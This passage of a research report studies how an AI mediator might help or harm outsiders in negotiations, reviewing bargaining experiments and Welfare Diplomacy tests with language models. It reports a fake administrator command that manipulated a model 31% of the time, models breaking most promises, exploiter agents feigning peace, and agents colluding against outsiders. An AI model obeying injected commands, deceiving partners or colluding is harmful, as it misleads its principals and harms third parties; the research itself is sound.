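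In the fourth experiment, all the outsiders had opposed interests. Before bargaining, half of the 55 pairs answered four questions about their possible future dealings with the outsiders, such as how today's decisions might influence the outsiders' later behaviour. The other pairs answered questions about the goods. The questions about future dealings were meant to create what Zhang and colleagues call an interdependence mindset. They raised the outsiders' average total from 1,814 to 1,921 and reduced the gap between the negotiators' and the outsiders' totals by about a third. The negotiators' own total rose only from 2,079 to 2,091, which is well within chance (p = 0.733), although the abstract describes better outcomes for all parties.

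The questions appealed partly to the students' self-interest by reminding them that they might need the outsiders one day. The questions may also have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see.

These results suggest that a mediator could redesign deals to help outsiders. The students missed swaps that would have done so without lowering their own combined payoff, and a mediator that checks every combination would find them. Principals would have little reason to object. But it's unclear how often such swaps exist between states. All of the participants were negotiators and the outsiders were only numbers in a table, so no student earned less because outsiders were neglected. The deals also gave the outsiders larger or smaller benefits rather than burdens such as pollution or debt, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people bargained more selfishly over burdens.

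### When helping the outsider costs something

In the reservoir game, A gives up 15 points and B gives up 8 under the milder deal. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, studied a starker version of this problem, in which every point for the outsider came from the bargainers. The experiment involved 144 students in Vienna, a third of whom had no say. The others bargained in pairs over how to divide 72 points between themselves and one of the powerless students. They had two minutes and could exchange as many proposed splits as they liked, but could not use words. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing. They played 20 rounds with changing partners, and Schwaninger concentrated on the last 15, after behaviour had settled.

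The agreements gave the outsider about 16% of the points on average, roughly half of an equal three-way share. About 35% of pairs gave the outsider nothing, 24% gave exactly a third, and 10% gave a sixth.

When the outsider received something, the two bargainers kept equal amounts for themselves in 94% of cases. The students' generosity varied widely when Schwaninger had them decide alone. Yet generous students almost never paid for the outsider by themselves while a selfish partner kept more, so if the partner wouldn't contribute, the outsider usually got nothing.

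A model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explains this pattern. It assumes that people dislike having less than someone else and also dislike, at most equally strongly, having more. With three people, the utility of person *i* is

*u*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − (*α*ᵢ/2) Σ max(*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ, 0) − (*β*ᵢ/2) Σ max(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ, 0).

Here *y* is a person's payoff, and the sums run over the other two people. *α* measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and *β* measures how much they dislike being ahead, where *β* is less than 1 and no larger than *α*.

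In this model, a bargainer may want to give to the outsider jointly with her partner, but never alone. Suppose the two have split everything evenly between themselves. If she alone gives the outsider a point, she loses that point, and falling one point behind her partner lowers her utility by a further *α*/2. Her lead over the outsider shrinks by two points, which raises her utility by *β*. The net effect is *β* − 1 − *α*/2, which is always negative. If both bargainers give a point, she still loses one, but her lead over the outsider shrinks by three and she stays level with her partner. The net effect is then 3*β*/2 − 1, which is positive if *β* is above two thirds.

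Schwaninger also tested a rival model, in which people compare their own share only with the average. Under this model, a selfish bargainer could keep more while a generous one paid for the outsider. The rival model explained the results significantly less well.

A mediator that redesigns a deal should therefore consider how the principals share the sacrifice, as well as its size. An equal share is harder to define in the reservoir game than in Vienna. A gives up almost twice as much as B, but they end up with nearly the same score, 65 and 62. Schwaninger's bargainers started from identical positions, so equal sacrifices produced equal results, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two A and B would insist on.

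The same behaviour seems to appear outside this game. *I Share, if You Share* (Schwaninger, 2019), an earlier version of the study, cites experimental markets in which buyers and sellers split the extra cost of a less harmful product equally. It also cites research on European asylum policy, where citizens cared deeply about whether countries shared the responsibility fairly. The parties there are states and the outsiders are refugees, so this example is closer to a treaty than any of the student games.

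### When the outsider is watching

Telling an outsider about a deal might help even if the outsider can't retaliate, because people often behave better when someone is watching. Sääksvuori and Ramalingam (2015), in *Bargaining under surveillance*, tested this with 384 participants in Germany and the United Kingdom, in groups of three. One person proposed how to divide 29 units of money among the three. A second could accept the proposal, or reject it and leave everyone with nothing. The third had no vote. Before the proposal, the first two could chat in writing for up to three minutes.

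In the basic version, the third person couldn't see the chat and received 4.94 units on average, or 17% of the money. In another version, the third person read along and the bargainers knew it. The average was then 4.48 units, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.635).

The experiment had only 31 groups in one version and 25 in the other, so it could have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the results rule out an increase of more than about 1.25 units, a quarter of what the third person received anyway.

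In their chats, some pairs decided to give the third person less than they had first considered. In one unobserved group, the proposer suggested 10 units for each bargainer and 9 for the third person. The responder said that the third person had no say and that the two of them should take more, and they settled on 12 each and 5 for the third person. Sääksvuori and Ramalingam report that in every version of the experiment, most pairs came to agree that they had little reason to be generous to the third person.

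In three further versions, the third person could pay to watch. Most were willing to, and they offered about as much on average to watch strangers (0.78 units) as to watch the pair who decided the third person's payoff (0.83). Curiosity explains this better than a hope of influencing the result.

Sääksvuori and Ramalingam also asked the third parties to guess their own share, and the average guess was too high in every version. The error was largest, at 3.58 units, when third parties could buy the right to watch and the bargainers would know whether they had. The researchers suggest that people may overestimate what transparency achieves, but the evidence is mixed. The average guess was 7.21 units in that version and 6.68 in the basic one, so the prospect of being seen to watch raised it only slightly. Much of the larger error came from lower actual payments. Third parties who watched without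 having to pay guessed 6.16 on average, less than those who couldn't watch.

The outsider's knowledge of the harm made no detectable difference in the experiment. But the bargainers were anonymous, and the outsider couldn't speak, complain to anyone, or refuse to cooperate later. A government that learns of a harmful treaty can usually do at least one of these things. The result therefore applies directly only to a mediator that discloses the harm to an outsider without leverage, and we can infer little from it about publication.

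### When cooperating means doing harm

Outsiders mostly fared badly in the studies described so far. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found more concern for them in a different kind of game, the prisoner's dilemma. In it, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Many people cooperate anyway, especially if they expect the other player to. In this version, cooperation also took money from a passive outsider, much as two companies that agree to keep prices high take money from their customers.

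The harm significantly reduced cooperation. *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas* (Zhurakhovska, 2014) reports that this effect remained after accounting for how much cooperation players expected from their partner, so self-protection doesn't fully explain it. A relatively small harm was enough to produce the effect. Some players were evidently willing to let down their partner to spare the outsider. Engel and Zhurakhovska attribute this to guilt, which was strongest when the players also enriched themselves at the outsider's expense, as they do in a parasitic deal. In a follow-up, *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), the harm particularly reduced cooperation among women prone to guilt.

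Three differences might explain why these players spared the outsider when Zhang's negotiators overlooked theirs. First, harming the outsider meant taking money away in the prisoner's dilemma, but only failing to pass on a benefit in Zhang's negotiations. Second, a player who defects to protect the outsider also avoids being exploited. Third, players in a prisoner's dilemma decide separately, while bargainers can reassure each other that the outsider doesn't matter, as they did in the chats. No experiment here separates these explanations. If the first is right, a mediator might get a better response by telling the principals that they are taking water from C than by telling them that C could have had more.

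### When the outsider can pay

An outsider who learns of a deal may offer the principals money to agree to a less harmful one. The offer can fail even when everyone would gain, because the outsider doesn't know what the principals would do without payment.

In an experiment with 320 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, one player could carry out a project that was worth either 6 or −10 points to that player, with equal probability. Only that player knew which. The project also gave a second player 14 points in some groups and 24 in others, so it always increased the two players' combined points. The second player could offer a payment for the project, but if they reached no agreement, the first player could still choose whether to carry it out.

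Suppose a beneficiary gains 14 points if the first player carries out a project. Paying the first player 10 points would cover the loss in the bad case and leave the beneficiary with 4 points for certain. Paying nothing yields 7 points on average, because the project is profitable half of the time and the first player will then carry it out anyway. The beneficiary therefore does better on average by paying nothing. With a benefit of 24 points, paying 10 is better because it leaves 14 for certain, while paying nothing yields only 12 on average.

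When the beneficiaries could make only one offer, most of them roughly followed this logic. Their most common offer was 0 for the smaller benefit and 11 for the larger. Letting the players chat and bargain freely for three minutes led to more projects, but projects that cost the first player money still went ahead only about half the time when the benefit was 14.

The same reasoning applies to C when it decides whether to pay A and B to fill the reservoir slowly, since C would waste its money if they were going to do so anyway for engineering reasons. An outsider is most tempted to wait and see when the harm is moderate, so disclosure followed by payment may work better for large harms than for smaller ones. The mediator could help by telling C how much slower filling would cost A and B, but this goes much further than disclosing the harm, and few governments would forgive a mediator for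 it.

### What to expect from each policy

The Vienna results suggest that, under silent assistance, human principals dividing a gain would leave the outsider something in about two thirds of deals, with many zeros and many equal shares. A simulation whose principals always give nothing, or always give about a sixth, would not reproduce this pattern.

A mediator's refusal to help would probably stop few simple deals. Without any help, bargainers in Vienna agreed in 703 of the 720 negotiations that Schwaninger analysed, and responders in Sääksvuori and Ramalingam's experiment accepted 126 of 128 proposals. However, everyone got nothing if the bargainers failed to agree, and states often have better alternatives. Refusal should have more effect when a deal depends on trust, since the prisoner's dilemma results suggest that some people will back out of cooperation that harms outsiders if nothing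 binds them to it.

If the mediator tells only the principals about the harm, an estimate alone will probably change little. Zhang's negotiators could see the outsiders' exact scores and still neglected the outsiders. Adding reasons why the outsider will matter later should work better. Telling an outsider who can't act should have no effect, and these experiments did not test warning an outsider who can retaliate.

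Principals will probably accept a redesign readily if it doesn't lower their payoffs. If it does, they will probably accept it more often when they split the loss equally than when one of them takes most of it, even if the total loss is the same. Proposing the deal that harms the outsider less early on may also help. Schwaninger found that first offers had a lasting influence on the final split, although most agreements came in the last seconds.

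Students who bargain over small sums may behave differently from state delegations. Participants in Vienna earned about 29 euros on average across all their tasks, and those in Sääksvuori and Ramalingam's German sessions earned about 13. Diplomats have instructions from home and can tell themselves that any concession to an outsider is at their own citizens' expense, which could make them less generous than the students. But states deal with their neighbours for generations, and in Zhang's fourth experiment merely thinking about future dealings helped the outsiders. It is hard to say which influence would be stronger.

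The students also had no history with the outsider. A government may see the outsider as a rival and count the outsider's loss as a gain. It would then turn down even the swaps that left it no worse off.

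## Diplomacy and Welfare Diplomacy as test environments

The outsiders in the student experiments had to accept whatever the bargainers left them, but in the board game Diplomacy, a player harmed by a pact still has armies to use on the next turn. A game also lasts many turns, so an experimenter can follow a pact from the first private message to its effects on everybody else. The standard rules make it almost impossible to test redesigning a deal, but Welfare Diplomacy, a variant from 2023, removes that obstacle.

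### How the game works

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, which are provinces that can each sustain one army or fleet. Russia starts with four, the other powers start with three each, and twelve start unowned. The first power to hold 18 wins.

Each year has two rounds of moves, in spring and autumn. Before each round, the players talk privately, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They may break any promise. In winter, players who have gained centres may build units, and those who have lost centres must remove units.

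All units are equally strong, so one can't dislodge another without support from a third, which may belong to a different player. Suppose Turkey has an army in Bulgaria, Russia has one next door in Rumania, and Austria has one in Serbia. Russia can't take Bulgaria alone. If Austria supports the attack, two units beat one and Turkey loses the province. If Turkey hears of the plan in time, it can order a second army, in Constantinople, to support the defence, and the attack fails because it is two against two.

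Telling the outsider about a deal therefore has a definite but short-lived value in Diplomacy. With a warning, Turkey learns what Austria and Russia have agreed one round earlier than it would from seeing their revealed orders.

A mediator can only talk, so it matters how much talk affects the result. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the messages in a large set of games between people. Players who discussed concrete moves more often tended to gain more centres that year, but the correlation was only 0.24. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), the best-known Diplomacy program, Meta's Cicero (2022), exceeded human players in strategy. The paper set out to measure separately how well Cicero communicated. Good or bad tactical play can easily hide the effect of a mediator's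 words, so an experiment needs many runs.

### Why the standard game tests only part of the question

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* that in the standard game no player can do better without another doing worse. The game is constant-sum because the players' chances of winning always add up to the same total. If a pact raises the combined chances of Austria and Russia by ten percentage points, the other five players together lose ten. A mediator therefore can't redesign the pact so that it still benefits the principals but harms nobody. If the mediator rewrote it to spare Turkey, either Italy, Germany, France and England would bear the loss or the principals would have to give up their gain.

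Real agreements have no such rule. The milder reservoir deal was better for both principals than no deal, and it harmed C far less than the original did. An experiment in standard Diplomacy can still test refusal and disclosure, but it would make redesign look worse than it is.

The standard game does give some idea of how much a player loses by being left out of negotiations. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, let some computer players make contracts in pairs about the next turn. In the simpler kind of contract, two players agreed not to attack each other, while in the other kind they fixed every move that both would make. Each player simulated what might happen under different contracts and used the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory, to look for one that gave both sides a good gain over having no contract.

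Players who could make the more detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as players with the same strategy who couldn't communicate. The advantage grew with the number of communicators, so the highest ratio presumably comes from games with six communicators and one silent player. The silent player would then have won about 6% of the time, compared with 14% if all seven players were equal.

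O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a loss of similar size in an experiment with language models. In *Cooperate to Compete*, they built a simpler four-player conquest game because they thought Diplomacy rewarded planning more than coordination. When they barred one player from all negotiations, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. In both games, exclusion from the talks roughly halved a player's chances, though neither experiment isolates the effect of a single harmful pact.

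Kramár and colleagues' method could also supply the estimate of harm that every mediator policy needs. A complete score sheet is impossible for Diplomacy, where the players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders on a turn, so they used a neural network that estimates every player's prospects from the board position. The contracting players used only their own two estimates, but the network also produces one for Turkey. A mediator could compare Turkey's estimate with and without the contract and apply the harm cap to the difference.

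The same experiments suggest a way to set how hard an outsider hits back. At first, players who broke contracts whenever it paid won two to three times as often as those who always kept them. The researchers then introduced players who punished anyone who had broken a contract with them. A punisher chose moves to maximise

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the offender's, and *α* is the weight it puts on hurting the offender. With *α* set to 1 and a majority of punishers, contract-breakers won less often than the punishers did. A contract-breaker that had learned when to strike kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won at most 1.7% more often than the punishers. It usually waited until late in the game, when its victims were too weak to respond.

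These players would not have helped an outsider, because Austria and Russia break no contract with Turkey when they divide the territory around it. But an experimenter could give Turkey the same rule and have it start punishing as soon as it learns of the pact. A higher *α* would make Turkey retaliate harder, though its leverage would still depend on how many armies it has. A fixed *α* would make Turkey more determined than many governments are. Punishing also hurts the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that players who are free to learn may eventually stop doing it.

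### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules. After each winter, every player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units on the board. The game ends after a fixed number of years. There is no single winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

An army now costs its owner a point every year, so two players can both gain by disarming. This makes room for a redesign that hurts nobody. Suppose that Austria already has Serbia and Greece, Russia has Rumania, and the two are considering whether Russia should take Bulgaria from Turkey. If it does, all three countries will keep extra units to guard the new border. The next table shows centres minus units for each country in a typical year, with invented numbers of units:

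| Country | Russia takes Bulgaria | Turkey keeps Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Russia | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Turkey | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

Under the standard rules, Russia would be giving up a centre and getting nothing in return. Under Welfare Diplomacy's rules, it does better without Bulgaria, because holding the province takes two extra units and brings in only one extra point. If Russia needed one extra unit, it would break even, and if it needed none, it would gain from holding Bulgaria. Players can therefore still profit from harming others in Welfare Diplomacy. For example, Austria and Russia could conquer Turkey completely, disband their armies and collect points from its centres.

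To measure how well a group does, Mukobi and colleagues use Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains together:

*w* = (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Here *u* is what a player expects to get and *d* is what the player gets without a deal. In their experiments, *d* is zero and *u* is a player's average points per year. They report the seventh root of the product, which puts the result back in points per year.

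Multiplying the players' scores rewards equality more than adding them does, but the product can still hide harm to an outsider. If three players get 4 points each, the product is 64. If two of them make a pact that raises their scores to 6 and cuts the third player's to 2, the product rises to 72. An experiment about outsiders therefore has to report the outsider's own points.

Mukobi and colleagues also proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version of the game. This version has at least six players, each with a home centre next to an unclaimed one, and the unclaimed centres all border one another. Under the peaceful plan, each player takes its neighbouring unclaimed centre on the first turn, waits until an agreed year, and then disbands all its units. If anyone deviates, the others rebuild and seize that player's centres. The plan is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player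 can gain by departing from it while the others follow it. All players are better off the earlier they disarm.

The proof has an exception when the players disarm two years before the end. A player who cheats may then profit, because the others have too little time to retaliate. An experimenter can therefore weaken an outsider's leverage by starting the test closer to the end of the game.

The proof also covers only players who cheat alone. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out joint departures from the peace plan, such as a pact between Austria and Russia. A mediator could do the most damage in this case, by helping two players coordinate an attack that neither would risk alone.

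### How language models play

Mukobi and colleagues tested models from 2023 in ten-year games, with the same model playing all seven powers. GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. Many models did no better than a player choosing moves at random, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat that player, mostly because all sides disarmed.

The peaceful players were easy to exploit. In further games, one or two players behaved normally until the others had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed. They then switched to a program trained for conquest, and near the end they disarmed to collect points. Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The victims kept assuming the attacker was peaceful long after it turned hostile, and they failed to organise a joint defence.

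With two exploiters, the measured advantage was smaller. The measure compares each exploiter's points with what it earned in the peaceful games, then uses the result of the less successful exploiter. The pair conquered more of the map but had to share it, and the researchers had not designed them to work together. A mediator that silently assists them could coordinate their play.

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the weakness matters for any test of disclosure. If the model playing Turkey ignores a warning about its neighbours, disclosure will look useless. Before comparing policies, an experimenter should check that the model responds to truthful warnings.

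*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets almost any language model play the standard game without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and handles the messages. Even a fairly small model, with 24 billion parameters, can finish a game for about a dollar.

One of their experiments put Turkey in a position much like that of an outsider who has just learned of a hostile pact. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and it had one round of messages to change their minds. The experimenters told Turkey which kind of argument to use and ran each version 20 times. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved very little. Sincere apologies and lies worked better, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time.

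The target was always Mistral-Small, a weak model by current standards, and success meant only that a power stopped listing Turkey as an enemy. The result is still a reason to doubt that an outsider can protect itself by complaining. It also suggests a security problem, because the mediator will read messages from parties with strong reasons to manipulate it.

Duffy and colleagues found that models play very differently from one another and that instructions can greatly change a model's style. Mistral-Small at first ordered 58.9% of its units to stay put. The share fell to 24.1% after the researchers told it, in increasingly forceful language, that keeping units in place loses games. How willing the principals are to accept a harmful deal will therefore depend partly on how the experimenter words their instructions. That wording has to be the same under every mediator policy, and a careful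 experimenter would repeat the comparison with a milder and a more aggressive version.

The models also broke many of their promises, especially the kinds a partition depends on. They broke roughly 60% to 78% of promises to join an attack or support a unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral, according to another model that reviewed eight games per model. A harmful pact may collapse even if the mediator does nothing to stop it. Counting signed deals would therefore overestimate the harm to Turkey, which is another reason to count points.

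Newer models may be more dependable. O'Neill and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its agreements in their game, while human players kept 65.4%. It also accepted the first offer in 79.8% of its deals, compared with 56.3% for people. Principals played by such a model might accept a mediator's redesigned deal more readily than people would.

Another experiment put an intermediary into Welfare Diplomacy, but only as a translator. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, had Gemma 4 31B play all seven powers for four game years. Nash welfare was higher when the players exchanged real messages than when they were silent or sent random ones, so what players say affects results in this game.

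The researchers then divided the players into two language groups, with Russia in one and Austria in the other, and put a translation model between them. Welfare stayed fairly stable, but the numbers of failed orders and clashes between units varied more. The translation model turned "disarmament" into its opposite in 46 messages. Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes, but this correlation doesn't show that the errors caused them. A mediator could likewise change how often countries fight without changing total welfare much, so a test should record both.

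### Mediators that talk and mediators that move

Mukobi and colleagues suggest adding a mediator to Welfare Diplomacy, meaning an extra player who tries to maximise everyone's welfare. The mediator in this report has a different aim because it works for two principals. It also has different powers from mediators in game theory, which are usually devices that make moves for the players.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators of that kind with six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. A player could hand its decision to the mediator, whose complete plan was public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated, but defect for a player who delegated alone. The models proposed the plans and voted on them. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was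 0.07 without any help and 0.70 with a mediator. It was slightly higher, at 0.80, with contracts that let players pay each other.

Everyone affected by these games is also a player. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Engel and Zhurakhovska studied, cooperation took money from a passive outsider. A mediator this effective would greatly increase the harm in that game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate while disregarding others, for example by colluding.

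The mathematics of an earlier design makes the gap easy to see. The Pareto mediator, which McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, first looks at the moves *s* that all players have submitted. It then picks new moves *s*′ for the group *D* of players who delegated, so as to

maximise Σ *u*ᵢ(*s*′) over *i* in *D*, subject to *u*ᵢ(*s*′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*) for every *i* in *D*.

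Everyone else's moves stay as they were. For example, if both players in a prisoner's dilemma choose to defect but delegate to the mediator, it makes both cooperate, and each gets 2 points instead of 1.

The condition protects only the players who delegate. If Austria and Russia delegated and Turkey didn't, the mediator could still take Bulgaria for them at Turkey's expense. To prevent this, we can add a condition that no player *j* outside the group may lose more than the harm cap *h*: *u*ⱼ(*s*′) ≥ *u*ⱼ(*s*) − *h*. With a cap of zero, the mediator couldn't improve anything for its clients in standard Diplomacy, since their gains have to come from other players. In Welfare Diplomacy, it often still could.

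An older design, which McAleer and colleagues call the punishing mediator, is worse for outsiders because it uses the players who have delegated to hurt anyone who hasn't, to pressure everyone to join. In a game where two learning players had to keep a river clean, the players never learned to delegate to this mediator, because a player who delegated alone also got a low reward.

A mediator between states can't move their armies, and the states can ignore its advice, so it is closer to the weaker type McAleer and colleagues describe, which only recommends moves. The success of delegation in *CoopEval* is therefore poor evidence of how often principals would follow a redesigned treaty. A mediator that makes the moves can stop its plan by refusing to carry it out, but if one that only gives advice refuses, the principals still have everything it told them.

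### A mediator in the Balkans

The four Balkan centres (Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece) suit a test because several powers want them. Mukobi and colleagues expect Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy to disagree over how to divide them in Welfare Diplomacy. In the test proposed here, Austria and Russia are the principals and Turkey is the outsider.

The experimenter starts a game of Welfare Diplomacy, stops it in the spring of the second year and saves the position. Austria has an army in Serbia and another next to Greece, which is still unclaimed. Russia has one in Rumania and Turkey has one in Bulgaria. Five years remain. Austria and Russia negotiate over the region with the mediator's help. Turkey can still move its units, collect points and write to Italy and the other powers, but it can't join or read these talks.

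The experimenter runs the game from this position under six conditions: no mediator, silent assistance, refusal, disclosure to the principals, disclosure to Turkey, and redesign. The harm cap applies to Turkey's expected loss of welfare points, and any warning to Turkey must arrive before the players submit their orders.

The main result is Turkey's average total of welfare points under each policy, minus its average without a mediator. Suppose Turkey averages 9 points without a mediator, 5 with silent assistance and 8 with refusal. Refusal then leaves Turkey 3 points better off than silent assistance does, but 1 point worse off than having no mediator, perhaps because the principals kept a useful draft from before the mediator withdrew. That 1-point loss can be detected only if some games are run without a mediator.

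The experimenter should also record the points of both principals and of Italy, which may want Greece for itself. A redesigned deal that compensates Turkey at Italy's expense still harms an outsider. In *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels each proposed Diplomacy deal as benefiting both sides or only one. The experimenter can adapt this method to see what kind of deals the mediator encourages, but the model would also need to label whether each deal harms someone outside the conversation.

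Because the games vary so much, each condition needs many runs. A common rule of thumb is to divide the standard deviation by the difference to be detected, square the result, and multiply by 16. If Turkey's total has a standard deviation of 4 points and a difference of 2 points matters, each condition needs about 64 runs, or 384 altogether. Mukobi and colleagues and Mohammed and colleagues used five runs per condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of nearly two standard deviations or more. At about a dollar per game for small models, 384 runs are affordable. Stronger models cost far more. Duffy and colleagues spent $250 on 20 games with OpenAI's o3 in just one of the seven seats.

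Experimenters can answer some of the questions before the full runs by using what Duffy and colleagues call Critical State Analysis. They save one important moment and replay only that phase, between 30 and 120 times. This processes about an eightieth as much text as the same number of full games. Replays of the spring negotiation could show how often Austria and Russia agree to attack Bulgaria, with and without the mediator, and whether a warning makes Turkey defend it. They can't measure welfare points, which depend on later years, so the full runs are still necessary.

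Replays also help the experimenter choose the starting position. All the policies will look alike if Austria and Russia hardly ever attack Turkey even with silent assistance, since the mediator then has no harm to prevent, or if Turkey is doomed whatever happens.

A second set of replays can test whether the content of a warning matters, since Turkey may become more cautious simply because the mediator sent it a message. In a control version, the mediator sends Turkey a message of the same length about something harmless. If Turkey reinforces Bulgaria equally often after both messages, the warning's content had no effect on that decision.

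The experimenter can then vary the conditions that changed the ranking in the reservoir game. Giving Turkey more units, or more years to retaliate, increases its leverage. Raising the number of units Russia needs to hold Bulgaria makes a milder deal more attractive to both principals. The experimenter can also check the mediator's forecasts by comparing its estimate of Turkey's loss with the average loss across the runs.

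Geography may also affect the results. Turkey sits in a corner of the map, so few neighbours can threaten or help it. A second test could have England and Germany divide Scandinavia while Russia is absent. Russia has more centres and borders more rivals than Turkey, so a warning might be more useful to it, or it might be too busy elsewhere to act on one.

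## Whether language models can stand in for stakeholders

In the reservoir game and in Welfare Diplomacy, a points table sets each player's goals. Real ministries have aims they can rank but not add up into a single score, and limits they will not relax for any compensation. Simulated stakeholders can have both, but they have to behave roughly as the real parties might, which is a different skill from bargaining well.

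### Building a simulated stakeholder

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) uses a typical design. Each agent has a private brief with its name, organisation, aims in order of priority and red lines. On its turn, an agent receives this brief, a description of the situation and the last five turns of the public record, and replies with one of five moves (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and a short reason.

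In the reservoir case, State A's brief might rank early electricity above good relations with State B and forbid foreign inspectors at the dam. State B would have its own brief, and neither state would see the other's.

Seemingly minor details can change the results greatly. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, for at most ten periods. The share of games that ended in an attack rose from 65% when the models didn't know the number of periods to 100% when the instructions gave it. Treaty talks with an announced last day could go wrong in the same way.

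The language of the instructions also affects how simulated negotiators behave. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) reports that simulated buyers and sellers broke off 39.1% of negotiations in English but only 15.7% in Korean, using translations of the same personas. The gap was smaller with a second model.

Andric distinguishes solvers, models that look for the best move, from samplers, which reproduce the range of things people might do. People concede late, misjudge their leverage, settle for mediocre terms and sometimes fail to agree. A mediator between governments will work with people like that, so a test of its policies needs samplers. Two perfect solvers might find the harmful deal by themselves every time, which would make the mediator's refusal to help look useless for a reason that has little to do with how governments behave.

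### Fifteen turns without agreement

Andric tested this in three invented negotiations over regulations. In two of them, a financial authority, a large bank, an investment bank, an industry association and a public-interest group discuss limits on banks' trading for their own profit. The industry is divided in one and united in the other. The third negotiation is about which electricity users lose power first in an emergency. Each has five agents and fifteen turns, so an agent speaks about three times. The authority decides whatever the parties leave unsettled.

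A simple program labels the endings. It records a compromise if at least three of the last ten moves are concessions and they come from at least two agents. It records a consensus if at least eight of the last ten moves are concessions or support, including every move in the final round. Almost everything else counts as no agreement.

The table shows how many of 45 runs ended in agreement for each model and setup. In "Reasoning" mode, which most developers offer, a model thinks privately before it answers.

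| Model | No notes | Reasoning, no notes | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | no such mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. Reasoning didn't change that, but it changed how the failures looked. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run, which anyone reading the transcripts would notice. DeepSeek's failures with reasoning were much harder to notice. In the electricity talks, its agents softened their positions in 93% of runs, and all fifteen runs followed different paths, but every run ended with some party still rejecting another's core demand. When Andric gave DeepSeek more room to reason, it reached agreement in 2 of 45 runs.

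The agents that usually reached agreement kept private notes. Before each move, they rewrote five short entries: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of their opponents, and the open issues. The extra writing alone doesn't explain why they agreed, because agents with notebooks on other subjects never did, and neither did agents that could think in private without set headings.

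Andric also had software compile a summary for Gemini in the talks with a divided industry. Agents that read the summary but wrote nothing made only counter-proposals, and all fifteen runs failed. Andric concludes that a model has to write the notes itself. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the summary listed only who had softened their position and how many turns remained. It left out the open issues and the assessment of opponents, and either omission could have contributed to the failures.

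The result complicates simulations of mediators, since summarising positions is a large part of a mediator's job. If simulated principals don't benefit from a summary someone else wrote, the simulation will understate how much silent assistance helps principals.

To check that the rules allowed agreement at all, Andric replaced the models with simple programs. One of them concedes with probability

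(*t*/*T*)^*β*,

where *t* is the current turn, *T* is 15, and *β* is a stubbornness value between 0.5 and 3. On turn 12, a program with *β* = 1 concedes 80% of the time and one with *β* = 3 about half of the time. Groups of these programs agreed in 14 of 15 runs. They still agreed in 13 of 15 when Andric added random errors, and so did groups that mixed several strategies. Programs that waited until the others had softened enough agreed in 7. Programs that never conceded always failed, as did programs that mostly waited for someone else to concede first. The models without notes resemble the programs that failed.

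Holding out until the end might have been sensible, though, because the instructions told every agent that the authority would decide open issues "based on positions taken". Andric answers that the conceding programs and the note-taking models reached agreement under the same rule. This shows that agreement was possible, but the game has no points, so nobody can tell whether a party that conceded did better. Two states negotiating a treaty usually have no authority above them that will settle the rest, so the figure of 314 out of 315 may be weak evidence about treaty simulations in general. The DeepSeek runs are the more useful warning, because nothing in their lively and varied transcripts indicated that the endings were all the same.

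### Checking the endings in both directions

Andric's plausibility check tests whether people might produce the same mix of endings as a simulation. A simulation fails if nearly every run ends without agreement or if nearly every run ends in compromise.

With few runs, an extreme result could be luck, so Andric uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. When all of *n* runs end the same way, this lower end is approximately

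*n*/(*n* + 3.84).

Fifteen failures in 15 runs suggest a true failure rate of at least 80%. For the 135 runs with reasoning, the lower bound is 97%.

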